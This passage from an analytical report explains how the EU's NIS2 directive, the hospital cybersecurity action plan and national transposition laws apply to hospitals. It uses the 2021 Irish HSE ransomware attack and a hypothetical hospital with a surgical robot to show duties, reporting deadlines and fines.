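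The directive did help in one respect. To comply with it, the HSE had listed its essential applications, and after the attack its technicians started by restoring the seven on that list, which was the closest thing they had to a plan. But the HSE ran more than a thousand applications and had no complete record of which depended on which, and the technicians later had to reorganise the work around whole clinical services.

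### The EU's plan for hospitals

Attacks on health services remain common. According to the European Commission's *A healthcare sector resilient to cyber threats*, an overview last reviewed in June 2026, the sector has suffered more incidents in recent years than any other critical sector in the EU. If this ranking relies on mandatory reports, it partly reflects how many health organisations each state has required to report, and Finland alone had designated a very large number. A simple count also gives the shutdown of a national health service the same weight as an incident in one clinic.

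The European Commission responded in January 2025 with its *European action plan on the cybersecurity of hospitals and healthcare providers* (2025). The plan is a policy communication, so it does not bind hospitals or governments and adds no legal duties to those in NIS2. Under the plan, states "may" give small and medium-sized hospitals vouchers to pay for cybersecurity, and the Commission encourages states to ask hospitals to report ransom payments.

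The main part of the plan is a support centre for hospitals under ENISA, with an early warning service due by 2026. The plan also proposes a rapid response service staffed by private companies, as well as training, exercises and guidance on particular threats. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, observed that the centre would provide guidance and a catalogue of services but no direct support.

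By the autumn of 2026, the results were modest. ENISA had signed a three-year, €6 million agreement with the Commission to set up the support service. It had also published updated guidelines on cybersecurity in hospital procurement, which it described as one of the first deliverables under the plan. The Commission's June 2026 overview still referred to the early warning service in the future tense. The agreement provides €2 million a year for the whole EU, while the HSE estimated that repairing its own security would cost an average of about €94 million a year. The two sums pay for different things, but the EU money cannot cover the replacement of old computers.

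The plan may not have helped the HSE much in 2021. An early warning service would have sent another alert to a team that had already misread several, and the HSE did not call the response service it already had. Commission official Christiane Kirketerp de Viron said that a large majority of hospitals had never assessed their security risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU To Launch New Support Centre by 2026 to Boost Healthcare Cybersecurity*, but the HSE had assessed its risks and rated an attack as likely. Training might have been more useful, since PwC blames the misread alerts largely on a lack of expertise.

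The buying guidelines are the part most relevant to robots and other medical machines. They set out security requirements for suppliers and include a checklist that links each measure to specific threats. Before signing a contract, a hospital that follows them could ask the manufacturer how a machine should connect to the network and how long its software will receive updates. For machines it already owns, the hospital would have to rely on its existing contracts.

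## What NIS2 requires of a hospital

Under NIS2, a hospital has the same general duties as a power company or a waterworks. To see what these mean in practice, suppose a city owns a hospital company with 600 employees and an annual turnover of €90 million. The hospital has a radiotherapy department, several hundred infusion pumps and one surgical robot, which the manufacturer maintains over the internet.

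### Size and status

Article 2(1) of NIS2 applies the directive to public or private organisations of the types listed in its annexes if they are at least medium-sized. Annex I includes healthcare providers, so this hospital only has to check its size to know whether it is covered. Under NIS1, it would have had no duties until its government selected it.

The size limits come from Commission Recommendation 2003/361/EC, the EU's standard definition of small and medium-sized enterprises. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A medium-sized enterprise is larger than that but has fewer than 250 staff, and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. Staff are counted in full-time equivalents, so even if all 600 employees worked half-time, the hospital would have a staff count of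 300 and be a large enterprise.

Large organisations in the Annex I sectors are "essential entities" (Article 3(1)(a)). A hospital with 150 staff would normally be an "important entity", which has the same security and reporting duties but lighter supervision and lower maximum fines.

Public ownership does not by itself make a healthcare provider large under NIS2. Under Article 3(4) of the recommendation's annex, an enterprise generally cannot count as small or medium-sized if public bodies control 25 per cent or more of it, but Article 2(1) of NIS2 excludes that rule. The exclusion makes no difference to a hospital with 600 staff, which is large either way. A city-owned clinic with 40 staff and a turnover of €4 million, however, is normally outside the directive. If the rule applied, the clinic would count as large and face the same supervision as a university hospital.

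Under Article 2(2), NIS2 covers even a small clinic if, for example, it is the country's only provider of an essential service or its failure could significantly affect public health. NIS2 also covers organisations of any size that a state has named as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the companion law on physical security. States had until 17 July 2026 to name these organisations, which automatically become essential entities under NIS2 (Article 3(1)(f)). An island's only dialysis clinic, with only 20 staff, could come under NIS2 this way. Much still depends on the government's judgement for small providers, as it did for all providers under NIS1.

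The hospital must also register with the authority, giving its name, sector, contact details and IP address ranges. It must report any change within two weeks (Article 3(4)).

### The board's responsibility

The hospital's board must approve its security measures and oversee how staff carry them out (Article 20(1)). Board members must take training so they can identify risks and judge whether the measures are adequate (Article 20(2)). This might have helped the HSE, whose board heard about several security gaps six months before the attack without learning how serious they were.

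States must also ensure that board members can "be held liable" if the hospital breaches its security duties. The directive leaves the form of this liability to national law. It does not have to extend to third parties (recital 128), so a patient harmed by poor security cannot rely on NIS2 to sue a director. Article 20 also does not change national rules on the liability of public servants and elected officials, which may protect any city councillors on the board.

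### Which measures are proportionate

Article 21(1) requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures. In choosing them, the hospital considers the state of the art, relevant standards and cost, as well as its size, its exposure to risk, and the likelihood and severity of incidents. Article 6(9) describes risk as a combination of the magnitude of a loss or disruption and its likelihood. The article gives no formula for combining them, but organisations often multiply the two.

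If a hospital expects a ransomware attack to cost it €4 million and puts the chance of one at 5 per cent a year, its expected loss is €200,000 a year. Separating the medical devices from the office network would save an average of €100,000 a year if it halved that chance. On the hospital's own finances alone, the project would be worth doing for €70,000 a year but not for €150,000. But Article 21(1) also requires the hospital to consider the "societal" impact of incidents, which includes the effect on cancer patients whose treatment would stop. The 5 per cent is also little more than a guess. The HSE put its own risk of a serious incident at 75 per cent, and at that level the same project would save €1.5 million a year.

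Article 21(1) is broader than the equivalent duty in NIS1 in two ways. First, NIS1 protected only the systems behind essential services, whereas NIS2 covers all the systems the hospital uses for its operations, including the gift shop till. The wider scope makes sense because the attack on the HSE began with a single employee's computer. Second, the measures must limit the impact of incidents on the people who receive the service, not just keep the service running. The hospital must therefore guard against an attack on a robot that injures one patient, even if the rest of the hospital works normally.

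### The ten measures

Article 21(2) lists ten measures that every essential or important entity must take. The hospital examples in the table are illustrative, because the directive gives none.

| Article 21(2) | Measure | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Policies on risk analysis and system security | Work out what would happen if the robot stopped, or received false data, during an operation |
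| (b) | Incident handling | Tell nurses whom to ring at 3 a.m. if a pump shows settings that nobody entered |
| (c) | Business continuity, including backups and crisis management | Keep offline copies of radiotherapy plans and practise working on paper |
| (d) | Supply chain security | Require the robot's manufacturer to report break-ins to its own network |
| (e) | Security in buying, developing and maintaining systems | Ask how long a new scanner will receive security updates, and install them |
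| (f) | Checks on whether the measures work | Pay testers to try to reach the operating theatre from the visitors' Wi-Fi |
| (g) | Basic cyber hygiene and training | Change the factory passwords on infusion pumps and teach staff to spot suspicious emails |
| (h) | Policies on cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption | Encrypt laptops and the scans sent to other hospitals |
| (i) | Staff security, access control and asset management | Close a surgeon's account on the day she leaves, and keep a list of every networked device |
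| (j) | Multi-factor or continuous authentication and secured communications, where appropriate | Ask remote technicians for a second proof of identity, and keep emergency phones that work without the network |

The measures must follow an "all-hazards approach", which covers theft, fire, flood and power cuts, so physical protections such as a lock on the server room count as cybersecurity.

The words "where appropriate" in points (h) and (j) matter in a hospital. A surgeon in sterile gloves cannot easily type a code from a phone during an operation, so the hospital might use a badge at the console instead. If old infusion pumps cannot encrypt data, the hospital could put them on a separate network, a basic practice in recital 89. A hospital that finds it falls short of the ten measures must correct this without undue delay (Article 21(4)), although replacing hundreds of pumps may take years.

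The hospital can use these measures to isolate the robot and record every remote session, but none of them would make the robot's controller reject a false command.

### Detailed rules for cloud providers, but not for hospitals

The ten measures leave many details open. "Backup management" could mean a nightly copy on the same network, which ransomware would encrypt along with the original, or an offline copy that staff regularly test. The Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 settles such questions for cloud services, data centres, managed service providers, search engines, online marketplaces, social networks and a few similar businesses. Its annex expands the ten measures into detailed requirements, such as testing backups, reviewing access rights and dividing networks into segments.

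The regulation does not apply to hospitals. Article 21(5) of NIS2 obliged the Commission to write detailed rules for the digital providers by 17 October 2024, but only allows it to do so for other sectors. Recital 84 justifies the difference by the cross-border nature of digital services, much as NIS1 did. This is a reasonable argument for common rules on cloud computing, but it does not explain why hospitals should have less guidance on protecting patients.

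National laws and guidance from the authorities supply some of the missing detail. Article 25 also requires member states to encourage the use of European and international standards, and recital 79 mentions the ISO/IEC 27000 series on managing information security. For the rest, the hospital has to rely on its own risk analysis. It could voluntarily follow the regulation's annex, which its cloud suppliers should already be applying. But the Commission wrote the annex for companies that mostly control their own software, while a hospital may have to wait for a manufacturer's approval before it updates a scanner.

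A company that hospitals own can also face much stricter rules than the hospitals themselves. If five hospitals set up a joint company to run their computers, it could be a managed service provider. The company would then have to follow the regulation's detailed requirements, while the hospitals would keep their discretion in how they meet their own duties.

### Reaching the robot's manufacturer by contract

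Article 21(2)(d) and (e) require the hospital to consider security in its relations with suppliers and in what it buys. Under Article 21(3), it must take into account the weaknesses specific to each direct supplier, the overall quality of the products and how securely the supplier develops them. This goes further than NIS1 and is aimed at attacks like the one on SolarWinds. To judge how the manufacturer develops its software, the hospital will mostly depend on certificates, test reports and the manufacturer's own answers.

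Recital 85 encourages organisations to put security requirements into their contracts. The hospital could ask the robot's manufacturer to connect only through a gateway that the hospital controls, and only at agreed times. The contract could oblige the manufacturer to supply security updates for the robot's expected life, say ten years, and a list of the robot's software components. It could also oblige the manufacturer to report a break-in to its own network within a day, since the hospital may not otherwise learn that an intruder could reach the robot.

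These duties would come from the contract. If the manufacturer broke them, the hospital could claim damages or perhaps end the contract, but the authority could not fine the manufacturer for breaching the hospital's duties under NIS2. The manufacturer may have its own NIS2 duties for the systems it uses. The company that supplies the software for the robot's motors is not a direct supplier to the hospital, and recital 85 merely suggests that hospitals "could" consider such companies. The hospital can ask the manufacturer to pass its requirements down the supply chain, but it will have trouble checking that this happened.

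If the manufacturer refuses, the directive does not forbid the hospital from buying the robot. The hospital remains responsible for the security of its systems even if someone else maintains them (recital 83), so it would have to make up for the missing protection in other ways. Member states can strengthen the hospital's position under Article 24 by requiring organisations to use products with a European cybersecurity certificate. The manufacturer would then need the certificate to sell to any of those organisations, regardless of what a single hospital could negotiate.

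### A ransomware attack by the clock

Suppose ransomware begins encrypting the hospital's servers at 02:00 on Monday 1 March. At 02:40, a nurse cannot open a patient's chart. At 04:00, a technician finds a ransom note on several servers and tells the duty manager that the morning's operations cannot go ahead.

The hospital must report the attack because it is clearly a "significant incident". Under Article 23(3), an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption of the service or financial loss for the hospital. It is also significant if it has caused, or could cause, "considerable material or non-material damage" to other people.

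The words "capable of" make the test much wider than the one in NIS1, which depended on actual disruption. The intruders in the HSE's network could have disrupted services long before they did, so under NIS2 the HSE would probably have had to report the intrusion as soon as it understood the warnings. The injury caused by a hijacked robot, which NIS1's measures of significance largely did not cover, would probably count as considerable damage to a person even if no other patient was affected. A false command that the surgeon stopped in time could also be significant, because it was capable of causing such damage.

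"Severe" and "considerable" remain vague, but the implementing regulation gives digital providers more precise tests. Among other things, they must report an incident that could cause a person's death, considerable damage to someone's health, or a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A hospital could use these tests, but they do not bind it. Article 23(11) allows the Commission to adopt equivalent tests for hospitals.

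The time limits in Article 23(4) run from the moment the hospital becomes aware of the significant incident, in this case 04:00 on Monday:

- By 04:00 on Tuesday 2 March, the hospital must send an early warning to the CSIRT or the authority. Where applicable, it indicates whether the hospital suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
- By 04:00 on Thursday 4 March, it must send an incident notification with a first assessment of the severity and impact. If it has found technical traces of the attack, such as the address of a server the attackers used, it includes them so that others can look for the same signs.
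- Within a month of that notification, so by 4 April if it uses the full 72 hours, it must send a final report on what happened, the likely cause and the measures it has taken.

These are outer limits, and each of the first two reports is due "without undue delay". The CSIRT may ask for updates in between. If the hospital is still dealing with the attack in April, it sends a progress report instead, and the final report is due within a month after the incident ends. The HSE needed 130 days to restore all its servers, so it would have had to do this.

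The CSIRT should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and give advice if the hospital asks for it (Article 23(5)). This is a good reason to report early, even with incomplete information. Reporting does not in itself increase the hospital's liability (Article 23(1)), though the report may draw the authority's attention to failures that do.

### Telling patients

The hospital must also inform the recipients of its services, "where appropriate", of a significant incident that is likely to affect those services (Article 23(1)). For example, it would have to tell patients that it had cancelled their operations. If a serious threat could affect patients, the hospital must tell them what they can do about it (Article 23(2)). It might warn patients who use a connected heart monitor at home to install an update. If the public needs to know about an incident, the authorities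 can inform the public or order the hospital to do so (Article 23(7)).

These duties concern future disruption and threats, so they do not clearly cover some injuries. If an attacker made the robot cut an artery and the hospital then took the robot out of use, Article 23 would not clearly oblige the hospital to tell the injured patient that an attack was the cause. The patient would have to rely on national patients' rights law, or on data protection law if the attack also involved personal data.

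### One attack, several reports

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has its own reporting duty. If attackers encrypt patient records, this is a personal data breach because the hospital has lost access to them, even if the attackers copied nothing. The hospital must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high. The hospital must therefore notify two authorities by Thursday morning.

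The MDR requires manufacturers to report device malfunctions that seriously injure or kill a patient, normally within 15 days, or 10 if the patient dies. EU law only requires member states to encourage hospitals to report such cases, though national law may oblige them to. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive also has a 24-hour reporting duty, but it leaves cybersecurity to NIS2, and the NIS2 authorities pass on critical entities' reports to the authorities responsible for those entities' resilience (NIS2, Article 23(10)). Conventus Law, a legal publisher, describes the information these laws require as "often … similar but not identical", which means extra work for staff during a crisis.

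The Commission tried to simplify this in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It proposed a single entry point for incident reports, under a new Article 23a of NIS2. ENISA would build it within 18 months, according to the European Commission's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A hospital would file one report, and the system would forward it to every authority entitled to it. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* calls this "report once, share many". Hospitals would still have to send the same NIS2 reports, but by a different route, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. The Commission also wanted to extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require reports only for high-risk breaches. If the breach met that higher threshold, the data protection report would be due on Friday instead of Thursday.

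France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued in a joint paper, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), that the central portal "would only add more complexity" and interfere with how they already handle reports. They have a point, because the CSIRT that helps the hospital is national, and a fault in an EU portal could delay that help. A central store of incident reports would also be an attractive target for attackers. But a company that operates in ten countries would be much better off with one portal than with ten.

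The governments largely got their way. By June, more than a dozen states supported a compromise in which ENISA would only run an information point and states could set up compatible entry points of their own (Pisonero, *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*). The negotiating position the Council announced on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) provides for an entry point in each state and an information point at EU level (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The hospital in this example operates in one country, so a national portal would be about as convenient for it as the Commission's version.

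Talks between the Council and Parliament cannot start until Parliament has a position. Parliament has paused its work on the package because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, is split, according to *Digital Omnibus* (7 December 2026), an article by Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that is lobbying for simpler rules. Besides the reporting provisions, the package contains far more controversial changes to privacy law. *Ranking* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments on those changes. A dispute about cookies could therefore delay a reporting portal for hospitals. In the meantime, the hospital has to follow the existing rules and send its reports separately, unless its country already offers a shared portal.

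### Supervision and fines

Because the hospital is an essential entity, the authority can inspect it even if there has been no incident or suspected violation. Article 32(2) allows random checks, regular security audits and security scans of the hospital's systems. If an independent body carries out a targeted audit, the hospital normally pays for it. For an important entity, such as the hospital with 150 staff, the authority acts only after receiving evidence that the entity may be violating the directive (Article 33(1)). The authority may therefore discover weak security there only after an attack.

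If the authority finds a breach, it can issue a warning, order the hospital to fix the problem by a set date, or appoint a monitoring officer to oversee compliance (Article 32(4)). If the hospital ignores these orders, the authority can seek to suspend the hospital's authorisation for some or all of its services, or to temporarily ban its chief executive from managing it (Article 32(5)). An authority is unlikely to suspend a whole hospital, but it might suspend remote maintenance or robotic surgery until the hospital has secured the robot.

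The maximum fine for an essential entity that breaches its security or reporting duties must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Article 34(4)). Two per cent of the hospital's €90 million turnover is €1.8 million, so the €10 million figure applies. That is 11 per cent of its turnover and 20 times the highest fine available in Ireland under NIS1. The 2 per cent figure is higher only when turnover exceeds €500 million. It is based on the turnover of the whole undertaking, so if the hospital belonged to a private chain with a turnover of €3 billion, the maximum would be at least €60 million. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4 per cent.

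These are maximums, and any fine must be proportionate. The authority considers the damage, any negligence, earlier breaches and how far the hospital cooperated (Article 32(7)). Failure to report a significant incident always counts as serious. If the data protection authority has already fined the hospital for the same conduct, the NIS2 authority cannot fine it again (Article 35(2)).

Public ownership may not protect the hospital from these penalties. Article 34(7) lets member states decide whether to fine "public administration entities", and Article 32(5) exempts them from suspensions and management bans. But under Article 6(35), a body qualifies only if, among other things, it has the power to make decisions affecting people's rights in the cross-border movement of persons, goods, services or capital. A ministry may have that power, but a hospital normally does not, so on a literal reading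 a city-owned hospital company can face the same penalties as a private one.

### Costs and results so far

Staff may be the hospital's largest recurring cost. To have one person watching for alerts at all times, it must cover 168 hours a week, which takes five or six full-time employees after allowing for holidays and sickness, or about 1 per cent of its workforce. A hospital of this size will probably hire a monitoring company instead. Recital 86 says it should choose carefully, because such companies have deep access to their clients' systems and attackers have targeted them too.

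ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, an earlier edition of the agency's annual survey, found that 89 per cent of organisations expected to need more cybersecurity staff to comply, and most expected a temporary or permanent rise in their security budgets. However, 32 per cent of organisations, and 59 per cent of small and medium-sized ones, were struggling to fill cybersecurity jobs. These are expectations and self-assessments from many sectors, so they are weak evidence of what a hospital actually spends.

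The evidence also comes mostly from large organisations. ENISA's *NIS Investments 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,080 professionals in sectors of high criticality, 83 per cent of them from large enterprises. The hospital with 600 staff is in that size class, but a clinic with 60 is not.

ENISA's NIS360 study for 2026 compares each sector's cybersecurity maturity with its importance to society. Health has become more mature but remains in the moderate band, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA identifies risk zone sectors in EU cybersecurity assessment*. It also remains in ENISA's "risk zone", the group of sectors whose maturity is below average and too low for their criticality, as Agence Europe reports in *Rail, drinking water and wastewater sectors enter cyber risk zone*. The improvement is encouraging but hard to credit to NIS2 alone, because many health organisations already had duties under NIS1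 and attacks such as the one on the HSE gave hospitals their own reasons to invest.

Hospitals also differ from one another in ways that a sector average doesn't show. ENISA attributes the uneven progress partly to skills shortages and the size of organisations, both of which put small providers at a disadvantage. A clinic with 60 staff must carry out the same ten measures as the hospital with 600, though on a smaller scale, and recruit from the same limited pool of specialists.

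## How member states turned NIS2 into national law

A hospital with 600 staff has duties under NIS2 only if its country has passed a law imposing them, and few countries did so on time. On 28 November 2024, six weeks after the deadline, the Commission sent letters of formal notice to 23 of the 27 member states, all except Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania, for failing to transpose the directive fully (European Commission, *The Commission calls on 23 Member States*, 2024).

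### From warning letters to the Court of Justice

A letter of formal notice opens an infringement procedure, and these letters gave governments two months to respond. The next step is a reasoned opinion, in which the Commission sets out its legal case and formally asks the state to comply. On 7 May 2025, the Commission sent reasoned opinions to the 19 states that had still not fully transposed NIS2, a number that Casarosa and Comandé give in *Implementing the NIS 2 Directive* (2026). On 8 July 2026, it referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court of Justice, as the Law Society Gazette reported in *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026).

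In an ordinary infringement case, the Court can fine a state only if the state fails to comply with a first judgment. Article 260(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes an exception for states that do not notify the Commission of the laws transposing a directive. The Commission can then ask for financial sanctions the first time it goes to the Court, and the Court may not impose more than the Commission asks for.

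The Commission has asked for a lump sum and a daily penalty from each of the four states, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. The lump sum penalises the delay so far, while the daily penalty is meant to end it and stops once the state notifies full transposition.

The insurance provider Aon used the Commission's published method to estimate that Ireland could owe about €2.8 million before any daily penalties, as Kitson reports in *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (2026). The estimate does not bind the Court. It comes to about €4,100 a day over the 22 months between the deadline and the estimate. If the Court also set a hypothetical daily penalty of €5,000, and Ireland notified its law 100 days after the penalty began to run, Ireland would owe another €500,000.

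These sums are small compared with the cost of an attack. In 2021 alone, that year's ransomware attack cost the HSE about 18 times Aon's estimate. The Record notes that states rarely pay, because they usually pass the law during the proceedings and the Commission then withdraws the case. But Kitson notes that Ireland has previously faced a fine of €4.5 million for transposing a telecommunications directive three years late.

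### The four states by December 2026

The Dutch Cybersecurity Act took effect on 15 August 2026 and makes the directors of care organisations responsible for the cybersecurity of their own organisation and its suppliers, according to Skipr's *Langverwachte Cyberbeveiligingswet nu van kracht* (2026). Organisations had to register from the same day, but more than half had not done so four days later, according to Monterie's *Helft NIS2-organisaties mist deadline* (2026). Wilman's *750 zorgorganisaties voldoen aan verplichte registratie onder cyberwet* (2026) reports that about 750 care organisations, though not all, had registered by 7 September.

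In October the Dutch government designated Z-CERT as the CSIRT for healthcare, giving it a statutory task of helping care providers with threats and attacks. Hospitals and other care providers that register now have a legal right to its support, as Wilman explains in *Geregistreerde zorgorganisaties krijgen wettelijk recht op ondersteuning bij cyberaanvallen* (2026).

In France, the National Assembly postponed its debate on the NIS2 bill again in October. A crowded agenda was part of the reason, but Boero's *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France* (2026) also points to a dispute over encryption. The deputies passed the bill on 17 November, by 464 votes to 64. It is not yet law, because deputies and senators still have to agree on a common text, according to LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026).

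The French bill would raise the number of organisations with reinforced cybersecurity duties from about 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000. The target for compliance is the end of 2028, according to Musset's *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations* (2026), so a French hospital may reach the required level four years after the EU's deadline.

Ireland's government published its National Cyber Security Bill only at the start of December, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026). In July, the responsible minister had expected to notify the European Commission by the end of the year that Ireland had transposed NIS2. That now looks very unlikely because the bill still has to go through parliament.

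Spain may take longest to transpose NIS2. Its parliamentary term had ended by 5 October, and more than 300 pending measures lapsed with it, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026). A new parliament will probably have to pass the transposing law, unless the government issues a decree-law, as it did for NIS1 in 2018. The delay may have little to do with cybersecurity. The Commission took Spain to the Court over NIS2 and over a directive on banks' own funds and liabilities on the same day, as Piñeiro reports in *Bruselas remite a España al Tribunal de Justicia de la UE* (2026).

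### Germany, Belgium and Ireland compared

Germany's NIS2 rules have applied since 6 December 2025, according to Hessel and Schneider's *Cybersecurity*. The biggest change for hospitals is that more of them now have cybersecurity duties. Under the old rules, a hospital with 24,000 inpatients a year was not critical infrastructure, because the threshold was 30,000. Section 28 of the amended BSI Act now covers organisations by size, as NIS2 requires. That hospital will have far more than the 50 staff needed to be covered, so it has to secure any surgical robot it uses along with its other systems.

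Reaching the threshold of 30,000 still brings extra duties. The operator of a critical facility must use systems that detect attacks (section 31(2)) and must prove every three years, through audits, inspections or certificates, that it complies (section 39(1)). The BSI supervises both hospitals, but only the larger one must routinely send it this evidence.

Belgium passed its NIS2 law in April 2024, almost six months before the deadline. Essential entities there can follow either ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or a national framework called CyberFundamentals (CyFun). The authorities presume that an entity that meets either one complies with NIS2. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium wrote CyFun by combining several international standards, including one for industrial control systems, and divided it into three assurance levels called basic, important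 and essential. These frameworks give a Belgian hospital much clearer guidance than the ten general measures in Article 21 of NIS2.

Ireland's bill divides supervision by sector among twelve authorities, with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in the lead. A specialised authority may better understand why a hospital cannot simply switch off a scanner to update it, but twelve authorities may interpret the same duty differently. The technical rules could resemble Belgium's. Casarosa and Comandé point out that the NCSC's draft guidance of June 2025 accepts CyFun as one possible model, alongside ISO/IEC 27001 and an American framework.

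The bill would also let the NCSC assess threats to an organisation with its consent and deploy sensors to detect attacks. Like the EU's planned early warning service, the sensors would help only if staff understood the alerts.

Audits can be much stricter than in Belgium. In Hungary, a decree of January 2025 prescribes a fixed set of interviews, document reviews and practical tests. If an organisation cannot produce a required document, the auditor must find it non-compliant. A hospital that had put its robot on a separate network could therefore fail the check because it had not documented this. A hospital with good paperwork might pass the document review despite a badly configured network, but the practical tests reduce the risk that the fault goes unnoticed.

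States can also choose whether to fine public administration bodies. The French bill allows sanctions against public agencies and local authorities as well as companies, according to LCP. This choice affects city councils more than city hospitals, because few hospitals meet the directive's definition of a public administration entity.

Under the French bill, Anssi, the national cybersecurity agency, could order a hospital to tell its users about an attack, or could announce the attack itself (Loupia, *Projet de loi NIS 2*, 2026). The agency could use this power if a hospital kept quiet about an attack on a surgical robot. The power does not give injured patients a right to be told, so they would depend on the agency's decision.

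### A hospital in a country without a law

No authority could fine a private clinic in Lyon with 600 staff for breaching NIS2 in December 2026, because an untransposed directive cannot by itself impose duties on private parties. The Court of Justice explained this rule in *Faccini Dori* (1994), a case about a consumer who wanted to cancel a language course. The EU can impose duties directly on private parties only where it has the power to adopt regulations. Giving an untransposed directive the same effect would largely erase the treaty's distinction between directives and regulations.

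The state cannot get around this by enforcing the directive itself. In *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987), Dutch prosecutors had charged a café with selling carbonated tap water as mineral water and relied on a directive that the Netherlands had not yet transposed. The Court held that a national authority may not use such a directive against an individual. Otherwise, a government could benefit from its own failure to legislate.

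In *Marshall* (1986), the Court let a dietician rely on an equal treatment directive against the English health authority that employed her, because the authority was part of the state. A patient could in principle use the same argument against a city-owned hospital, though NIS2 probably gives patients no rights to rely on. In any case, regulators need national law for their powers to inspect and fine.

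Once the deadline for transposing a directive has passed, national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as the wording allows, even if the member state has not transposed it. If a patient sued the Lyon clinic for negligence after an attack, the court might look at the ten measures in Article 21 when deciding what a careful hospital would have done, but it could not treat them as binding on the clinic.

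Some of the old rules also still apply. Article 44 of NIS2 repealed NIS1 from 18 October 2024, but repealing a directive does not repeal the national laws that implemented it. Ireland's 2018 regulations should therefore still bind the HSE, the Irish public health service, until Irish law replaces them.

This leaves the HSE with some of the same gaps as in 2021. For example, its duty to report incidents still depends on disruption to services, and the maximum fine is still €500,000. In France, hospitals outside the 500 or so organisations already covered do not have even the old duties.

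The robot's manufacturer, by contrast, cannot benefit from the delay, because the MDR is a regulation. The GDPR is also a regulation, so the Lyon clinic must still protect its patients' data. The gap is in the clinic's operational duties, such as keeping the robot on a separate network or preparing to work without it.

### What the differences mean for a rehabilitation robot

Differences between national laws can cause trouble for cross-border projects, even among states that have transposed NIS2. Casarosa and Comandé studied the problem for Fit4MedRob, a project funded by the Italian research ministry that develops robots for physical rehabilitation and personal care. The robots use sensors to collect data from patients and their surroundings, then turn it into movement. Hospitals, research institutes and laboratories develop the robots together, so these organisations need compatible security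 rules.

The study compares the laws of Italy, Belgium, Hungary and Slovakia on technical measures, and the laws of Italy, Belgium and Slovakia on suppliers. The supplier results matter most for robots, because contracts are the main way a hospital's duties can reach the company that builds or maintains the robot.

| State | Technical rules | What entities must ask of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | A national framework modelled on an American one, with data protection measures included | Security terms in contracts, checks before signing, and monitoring for the life of the product |
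| Belgium | ISO/IEC 27001 or CyFun | Contract terms at CyFun's highest assurance level only |
| Slovakia | The directive's minimum content, with reference only to EU certification schemes | Contract terms requiring equivalent security and incident reports, with a right to audit |

A hypothetical company with 20 employees makes the control software for a robot that helps stroke patients move their arms. A company this small normally has no NIS2 duties of its own. It supplies three hospitals, in Pisa, Bratislava and Ghent. The Ghent hospital applies CyFun at a lower level because it has only 150 staff.

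The Slovak hospital must require the company to take security measures equivalent to its own and to report incidents. The Italian hospital must investigate the company before signing the contract, perhaps by asking for an audit or checking where its components come from, and then keep monitoring it. CyFun does not oblige the Belgian hospital to put security terms in the contract. If an attacker broke into the company's update server, the Slovak hospital would have a contractual right to be told, but the Belgian hospital, which uses the same robot, might not find out.

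Requiring suppliers to have "equivalent" security is the strictest rule, but it may be unrealistic for a company of 20 people, which might sign the contract without being able to comply. Italy's approach of ranking suppliers by how critical they are seems more sensible, because a supplier whose product controls a robot's movements deserves more attention than one that prints its manuals.

The Italian framework also helps organisations avoid duplicate work by including measures for both the GDPR and NIS2. A hospital with a rehabilitation robot, for example, has to meet both, because the robot records how patients move, which is health data. Italy's standards body has also published a guide to what else organisations with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate need to do. CyFun covers only cybersecurity, but it combines more standards, and Romania is working out how to use it too.

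Casarosa and Comandé do not estimate the cost of these differences. If, for example, the company needed 20 working days to prepare security evidence for its first hospital and could reuse half of that work in each further country, supplying hospitals in three countries would take 40 days of preparation instead of 20. The extra paperwork would do little to protect patients. A large robot manufacturer could easily absorb the extra work, but a company with 20 employees might decide to stay in one country.

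The study compares legal texts, not what hospitals or inspectors do, and covers only four states, all of which had passed laws by January 2025. The researchers used Microsoft's Copilot to translate the Slovak and Hungarian legislation and checked the results against the literature. They also assume that every partner in such a project falls under NIS2, which is too broad. Article 6(41) excludes educational institutions from its definition of research organisations, so a university laboratory has duties only if its state has extended the law to it under Article 2(5) or it qualifies in some other way. Partners would have to check this in each country too.

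ENISA's guidance for digital providers offers a partial remedy by linking each EU requirement to matching parts of international and national standards. A company could use these links to reuse its evidence. But the guidance does not make the standards legally equivalent, so an inspector could still ask for more evidence.

### The Commission's proposed amendments

In January 2026 the Commission proposed COM(2026) 13 to reduce these differences. Its main tool is maximum harmonisation, but only for subjects on which the Commission has issued detailed rules under Article 21(5). On those subjects, member states could not impose further technical, methodological or sectoral requirements on the organisations the rules cover. For cloud providers, the existing implementing regulation would set the maximum requirements as well as the minimum.

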